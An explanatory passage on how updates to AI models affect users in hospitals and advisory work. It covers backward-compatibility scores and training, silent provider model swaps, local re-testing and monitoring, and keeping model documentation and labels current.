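A team can make more mistakes after an update even when the compatibility score is high. In the example above, the old model was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of them, so compatibility is 98%. The team's mistakes still double, because all the new errors are in cases the doctor doesn't check. Among the 300 patients for whom she trusts the AI, compatibility is 93%. Developers therefore need to know where users rely on the model as well as how many answers have changed.

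Developers can also train a new model to be compatible with the old one. Training normally minimises a loss L, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise L + λD, where D equals L on examples the old model got right and zero on the others. A mistake on an example the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as the same mistake on any other example. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

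### Models that change without notice

Many chatbots and other language-model tools run on the provider's computers, so the provider can replace the model without changing what users see on the screen. The new model may give different advice on the same facts. In the pension experiment, GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios than GPT-4o, although both worked from the same table of products. An adviser who had learned to tone down GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions would have made GPT-4o's too cautious by doing the same.

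A customer can ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before it changes. It can also keep a set of its own cases with known answers and run them regularly. A new version can make new errors even when its total score improves. If the old model got 180 of 200 cases right and the new one gets 184, the new one may have corrected 12 old errors and made eight new ones. Staff should read those eight cases. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so before comparing versions, the customer should run the old one several times to see how many answers change by chance.

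A model also needs a new local test when something outside it changes, such as the scanner, the alert threshold or the group of patients. Staff may not notice a decline in performance by themselves. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how a model performs across all patients. Hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before anyone had independently evaluated it.

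Hospitals also need to decide in advance what they will do with the results. *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools* (Khan, Hoodbhoy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 articles on choosing and running such tools. Of these, 21 covered planning and 15 covered monitoring or evaluation, but only six covered acting on what the monitoring found. A hospital could set a minimum share of alerts that must be right, and name the person who will rewrite the label, retrain staff or switch the tool off if the share falls below that minimum.

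### Documentation that updates itself

Many models have no documentation to update. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found no documentation file for 753,881 of the roughly 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025, or about a third.

They also built software that compares a proposed standard documentation template with the headings and words in more than 1.5 million existing files, so that the template can be revised to match what developers write. Revising the template doesn't update the facts about any model. It also treats common practice as best practice, which is risky when common practice is poor. None of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined explained what makes the model more or less accurate, so a template based on such cards could lose the section users need most.

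A hospital could automate part of its own label. Software can fill in the version, the date, the number of alerts and the share of checked alerts that were right. A person still has to work out where the tool now fails and what staff should do about it. Until someone has done that, if the software detects that the version in use is newer than the one on the label, it can replace the old advice with a notice: "These limits describe version 3. You are using version 4, which we have not tested here."

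People who learned the old limits may not open the label again, because they think they know what is in it. The hospital should tell them directly what has changed and what to do differently, for example: "The tool now finds small lesions in images from older scanners, but it misses more lesions near the heart than before. Search that area yourself."
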